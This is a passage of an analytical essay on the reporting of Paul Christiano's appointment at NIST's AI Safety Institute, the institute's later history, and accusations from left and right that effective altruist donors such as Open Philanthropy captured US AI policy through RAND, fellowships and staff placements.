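Early readers of the story did not see that praise. Another site reposted what appears to be the first version, *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of ‘effective altruist’ AI researcher*, which presents Kaushik only as a worried critic. It lacks his "extremely qualified" comment, his post on X, and the words "though non-political", which describe Christiano's job in the later text. The later headline also calls the appointment "potential" rather than "expected". Both versions make the same central claim with the same attribution, and both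 use the word "revolt". The changes made the article fairer to Christiano but added no evidence for the threats.

### Who were the sources?

Effective altruists argued over the story on the movement's main discussion site. One reader found nothing in the text to support the headline and suspected that the anonymous sources did not work at NIST. Another reasoned that Goldman would have said so if they had been employees. Someone replied that an employee might fear that even this detail would help managers trace the leak. This is a good reply, because reporters often agree on a vague description to protect a source, and "direct knowledge of the situation" could describe either an employee or an employee's friend.

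The word "revolt" is harder to defend. One reader thought it no great exaggeration, since a threat to resign is concrete, and put the chance that the story was broadly correct at more than half. But the same reader conceded that the headline would be clearly misleading if only one or two people had made the threat. Goldman did not say how many of the agency's roughly 3,400 employees had done so. Her phrase "staff members and scientists" implies several people, but she reported no letter, petition or meeting. It is quite plausible that some NIST scientists were angry, but Goldman did not show that there were enough of them to call it a revolt.

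Some people in AI safety welcomed the appointment but worried that NIST, which mostly writes standards for settled science, was a poor home for a field still arguing about its basic concepts. Others answered that Christiano's job was to test models, and that turning such tests into clear standards might suit NIST rather well. The worry was reasonable, and a measurement scientist could have shared it regardless of Christiano's beliefs. According to Goldman's report, though, it was his affiliation that upset the staff.

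In March, Goldman left out Christiano's most concrete tie, his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had listed him and Matheny among the five trustees when it announced the trust in 2023, and Goldman had described Matheny's seat in December. Christiano's new job would include testing the most advanced AI models, and as a trustee he had a say in choosing directors for a company that makes them. The conflict was easy to end, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reproduces a later statement in which Anthropic explained that he stepped down in April 2024 to take the government post. But anyone worried about the institute's objectivity had more reason to ask him about this conflict than about whether he was a longtermist.

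### The appointment

Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety on 16 April, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* says he would design and run tests of the most advanced models, above all for abilities "of national security concern", and advise on how to reduce the risks. Explaining the decision, Raimondo said that the institute needed top talent and that she and her colleagues had selected people who were "the best in their fields". The announcement describes Christiano's career at length but does not mention effective altruism, his seat on the trust or unhappy staff.

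The announcement supports one part of Goldman's story, that Raimondo backed the choice, although it is not unusual for a secretary to announce a senior appointment. It neither confirms nor refutes the claim that managers had rushed the hiring. Raimondo named four other people to the leadership team on the same day, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who would deal with civil society groups, and Mark Latonero, who had worked on NIST's earlier framework for managing AI risks. Christiano would run the testing, but he was one of seven leaders, under a director who had been in place since February.

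SiliconANGLE (2024) introduced him the next day as someone people had called a former "AI doomer", and recalled a podcast in which he had put the chance of doom at 50/50. A tester with that view might well look hardest for catastrophic abilities and give less attention to bias or fraud. That view would have less influence on the results, because other people can repeat a test and check whether a model can do what he reports.

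Nobody has publicly documented a resignation over the appointment, so the story still rests on its two or more original anonymous sources. But the threats may have been real, since people often threaten to leave and then stay, and a scientist may leave without giving a reason.

### What became of the institute

Reporters did document upheaval at the institute under the next administration. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described February reports that the government was about to fire as many as 500 probationary NIST employees, including most of the institute's staff. Kelly had announced her departure two weeks earlier. The institute survived, and in June Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

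The center dropped "safety" from its name but kept much of the institute's work. It stayed inside NIST and became the AI industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted Lutnick as wanting it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which is close to the brief Raimondo had given Christiano. An administration with no sympathy for effective altruism had kept the work that critics most associated with the movement, which suggests that interest in weapons risks didn't depend on effective altruism.

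Affiliations caused trouble again in April 2026, when Collin Burns lost the job of director of the US AI safety agency within days of getting it. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites Washington Post sources who said officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

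By November 2026 the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials, again anonymous, said the White House had recently become involved and that the center's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the center might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received.

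## From news reports to accusations of policy capture

Members of Congress had complained about AI safety grants before Goldman wrote about effective altruism in AI policy. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the outside research that the new AI Safety Institute planned to fund. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) quotes their complaint that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from criticism by subject experts. They wanted NIST to hold its grantees to the same standards as other recipients of federal research money.

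They were also unhappy with how NIST was choosing the grantees. In Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a committee spokeswoman said NIST officials had disclosed on 2 November that they planned to fund two outside groups, apparently without any competition or public notice. The officials didn't mention the plan at a public meeting on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

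The lawmakers named neither group as an intended grantee. They mentioned RAND only in a footnote, citing its recent paper on AI and biosecurity as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. Politico identified RAND as one of the intended grantees, citing an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large tech company, both anonymous. NIST responded that it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made".

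RAND did not comment on the grant but disputed the footnote. In a later version of the story, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick said the paper had gone through peer review as part of RAND's usual quality checks. Both sides may be right, since the reviews a think tank arranges for its own papers differ from those of an academic journal.

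The letter did not oppose the institute itself. Two months later, three of the six signatories, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, asked for another $10 million to set it up, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Stevens' office. But when Politico asked AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury about the letter, she already saw a larger problem. She thought Congress was noticing that people were using "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language" to capture the definition of AI governance.

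### Critics from the left and the right

The accusation appeared on the left before either Goldman or Bordelon reported on the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, from February 2024, builds on a May 2023 article by the same author. The author argued that CSET, the Georgetown think tank, had in effect directed the Biden administration's October 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China. The author's evidence was that White House officials with CSET backgrounds had earlier written and spoken at length in favour of such limits. The harm described was a more hostile policy towards China, with little attention to rules for American AI companies.

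The influence of Goldman's reporting is clearest in The Daily Beast's March 2024 article *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, which credited VentureBeat with the news of "a mutiny brewing" at NIST and Politico with the material on RAND. Goldman had reported Raimondo's part in Christiano's appointment only as hearsay, but The Daily Beast stated as fact that Raimondo was responsible for fast-tracking him. The Daily Beast also had to correct its claim that RAND had drafted the executive order.

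The same article cast suspicion on a report that the State Department had paid for, because its proposals resembled the movement's and one of its authors had been active on LessWrong. The report came from Gladstone AI, Mark Beall's company, and Beall had spoken scornfully of effective altruists to Goldman in January. By this standard, almost anyone who thinks AI is very dangerous counts as part of the network.

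The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* made a conservative case against effective altruists' influence on AI policy in April 2024, a week after Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment. It described an "infiltration" of agencies by effective altruists who, it said, were helping left-wing groups censor AI. To show what they wanted, it quoted a draft bill from an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, that would let a new agency seize model weights and halt the development of advanced AI. The author conceded that the bill was unlikely to pass, but feared that appointees would impose something like it anyway. Christiano's job was to test models, and it gave him no power to seize weights or halt development.

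Jacobin and The Federalist examined much the same donors and institutions. Jacobin saw hawks who were too hard on China, while The Federalist saw leftists who were too hard on American companies. Each publication's underlying objection was to a policy, and it pointed to the donors to help explain how that policy came about.

### Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz followed up the press reports with an official inquiry, writing to four agencies about staff whom outsiders were paying under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. His letter to Raimondo, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, cites Politico for the criticism of AI fellows and the New York Post for a claim that Moskovitz was paying people at the National Security Council and two departments. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside, although his two main examples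 of funders were individuals, Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

Cruz had a better point about records. The government should know who pays its staff, regardless of any theory about effective altruism, but agencies don't have to report these appointments to its central personnel office. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quotes a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the personnel office "does not know how often the program is being used".

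Cruz's letter to Matheny followed on 13 September. He relied on Politico for RAND's part in the executive order, and none of the 32 footnotes to his argument cites VentureBeat. He did not always repeat Politico accurately. He wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's help, but Matheny had been speaking at an internal meeting that someone recorded. He also referred to "substantial" written drafts, whereas Politico's source had described substantial help with drafting.

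Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* traces the organisation to Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna launched in 2011, before either company existed, to give away a Facebook fortune. The donors had funded the companies, through a grant to OpenAI and an investment in Anthropic. Cruz also described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic, which was nine months out of date. But his figure of $16 million for Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND in 2023 was right, and it left out a further $14 million for biosecurity.

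In September, Cruz added a charge of censorship. He said that Section 4 of the order contained a plan to control speech, and he linked it to RAND's research on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. Section 4 called for guidance from officials on labelling and detecting AI-generated content, but it set no rules for what Americans could say. The charge also fits badly with the rest of his case, because a donor who fears human extinction has no obvious reason to care about content moderation. Cruz did not show that Open Philanthropy had paid for any of the misinformation work.

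Some of Cruz's questions were good. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists five requests, including a detailed account of RAND's role in the order and a list of its meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023. The answers to these two could have shown who approached whom. RAND does not appear to have published a reply. Axios had predicted that a Republican Senate victory might lead to a long investigation. The Republicans won, but Trump soon revoked the order, which left less to investigate.

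### Matheny, Buchanan and Sacks

In September 2025, *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a Fox News article, focused on Matheny himself. It cited an anonymous former Defense Department official who accused him of deliberately placing people who shared his fears about AI in government and among its contractors. The article credited Politico for the information about RAND's part in the order. Its stronger evidence was a 2017 speech to effective altruists, in which Matheny said that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" for the movement and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence.

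The speech is good evidence of what Matheny wanted but weaker evidence of anything underhand, since he gave it at a forum and people with all sorts of political aims urge their allies to take government jobs. RAND's spokesperson said Matheny was interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service and believed policy needed a wide range of views. The spokesperson added that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI. That may be true of RAND as a whole, which does much other work, but Open Philanthropy classed its technology gifts to RAND under potential risks from advanced AI.

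In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published hiring records it had obtained. They show that Matheny, while at the White House, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. The Examiner presented this as a case of people with links to tech interests pursuing those interests' goals.

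Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule, had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He noted that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The records support him on one point, because Georgetown kept paying his salary but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately paid for his time at the White House. And Anthropic had not yet released a product when the chip limits began in October 2022.

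David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a much broader accusation in November 2025, saying that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning the American public against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of AI-risk groups and their donors. Sacks pointed to a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI did more good than harm. The countries differ in so many other ways that the poll is weak evidence that donors shaped American opinion.

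Open Philanthropy answered that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a stronger reply. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors had paid for a campaign about extinction, it had apparently failed to make extinction the public's main worry.

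By May 2026, the New York Post had extended the charge to newsrooms in *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists*. Sacks had shifted his criticism to the AI companies. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two companies were warning officials about powerful models with openly released weights. Critics including Sacks replied that rules against such models could amount to regulatory capture because they would shut out cheaper competitors.

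The most conventional version of the accusation doesn't depend on effective altruism. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so they stand to gain if the government restricts open ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer cannot update an open model's safeguards after release. He is right, and his company would also profit from a rule based on that argument.

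Sacks is open to similar questions. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) names him and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the main people who lobbied Trump in May against signing an order on AI. If Moskovitz's investment in an AI company matters because people he funded recommended rules, Zuckerberg's position as head of an AI developer matters just as much when he helps to stop them.

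### Ties since 2023

To show policy capture, the accusers need to establish three things beyond ties between donors, experts and officials: that the donors' money changed what the experts thought or which experts officials heard, that the experts shaped the rules, and that the rules served the donors or the companies at the public's expense.

The ties are easy to establish, and several of them have grown. Open Philanthropy went on giving to RAND after the controversy:

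| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, research, China studies and the graduate school |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI models |

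These gifts total $26 million, on top of about $30 million in 2023. The April 2024 entry is from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and the May 2025 entry is from its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Matheny decided how to spend both, as he did with the $5 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2024 and the $6 million it gave later.

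According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, Open Philanthropy gave the last gift specifically for Canary, so the usual defence that the donor sets no tasks is weaker here. RAND's *Canary* describes the project as a collaboration with METR, the testing organisation that grew out of Christiano's work, to study the risks of new models before their release.

Anthropic makes the kind of models that Canary was set up to study, and it has also developed closer ties to the donors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had hired Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. In the same year, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

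Much more money may follow. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for the fortunes that Anthropic's stock market listing would create. Its chief executive told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. But a grantmaker that depends on Anthropic's shareholders would have a reason to treat Anthropic leniently, and Cruz's phrase about a charitable arm would then be closer to the truth.

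### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Most of the evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy chose people who already agreed with it. Open Philanthropy first gave money to RAND in 2023, six years after Matheny's speech, and said it was impressed by his past work in intelligence, at CSET and in the White House. Jeff Alstott was circulating his plan for licensing AI in April 2023, the month of the gift, so the money is very unlikely to have changed his mind. Neither Cruz nor the official who spoke to Fox News named a researcher who had changed position after a grant.

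A donor can still have a large effect without changing anyone's mind. If the donor pays for training programmes, research centres and fellowships that mostly attract people who worry about catastrophe, officials seeking advice will find more of them than they otherwise would. Someone who studies bias in hiring software may be just as able but have no comparable patron. This seems the most plausible way for the money to have mattered, but it is hard to measure because nobody knows whom officials would have consulted without the money.

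The best reply to these accusations is that the advice was not uniform and that officials could get advice elsewhere. A person close to the Horizon Institute told the Washington Examiner that its fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and chip exports, and that some were sceptical of both. Schmidt, who had his own priorities, was also funding government science staff. Still, having several billionaires fund experts does little to reassure anyone who thinks that elected officials should pay for their own.

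### Who shaped the rules, and who gained?

RAND's own statements remain the best evidence of its part in the executive order. In 2023, its spokesman said RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, another spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had provided expertise "in response to requests from policymakers". These statements are compatible if officials asked for ideas and RAND proposed some. But Matheny had told his staff that RAND's analyses contributed to the order, so "no role" can only mean that he did not work on the text himself.

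People outside RAND also had the White House's attention. Biden had put his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, in charge of AI strategy. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* opens in the spring of 2023 with Reed already worried that people weren't alarmed enough about AI, and meeting Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of his colleagues. Reed did not need RAND to tell him that AI was dangerous, though he may well have needed help deciding what companies should report.

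The chip limits are a clearer case of personal influence, because Buchanan held a White House post and worked on them directly. The evidence for the Horizon fellows' influence is thin. The Washington Examiner found two whose published profiles mentioned export controls, and a third in the office of Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Banks, a Republican, has also written jointly with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren about chip sales to China. Many politicians want to keep such chips from China without prompting from effective altruists.

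The claim about who gained is the hardest to prove. The executive order required the largest developers, including Anthropic, to report to the government, and lasted less than 15 months. Limits on chip exports hold back the Chinese rivals of American AI companies, but they also reduce American chipmakers' sales. Restrictions on open models would help Anthropic and OpenAI most directly, but would also hurt researchers such as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

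Anthropic has sometimes asked for stricter rules for itself. In Massachusetts it endorsed a version of an AI safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A company that only wanted to limit its own regulation would have backed the weaker version, although stricter rules can still protect it from new competitors.

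Whether such rules harm the public depends mostly on how dangerous the models are. If a stolen or freely released model could help somebody start a pandemic, a rule that prevented this would be worth having even if it made Anthropic richer. If the danger is slight, the rules reduce competition and open research with little benefit to the public. A list of grants doesn't show how dangerous the models are, and as Adelstein told Roytburg, the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious is no argument against it.
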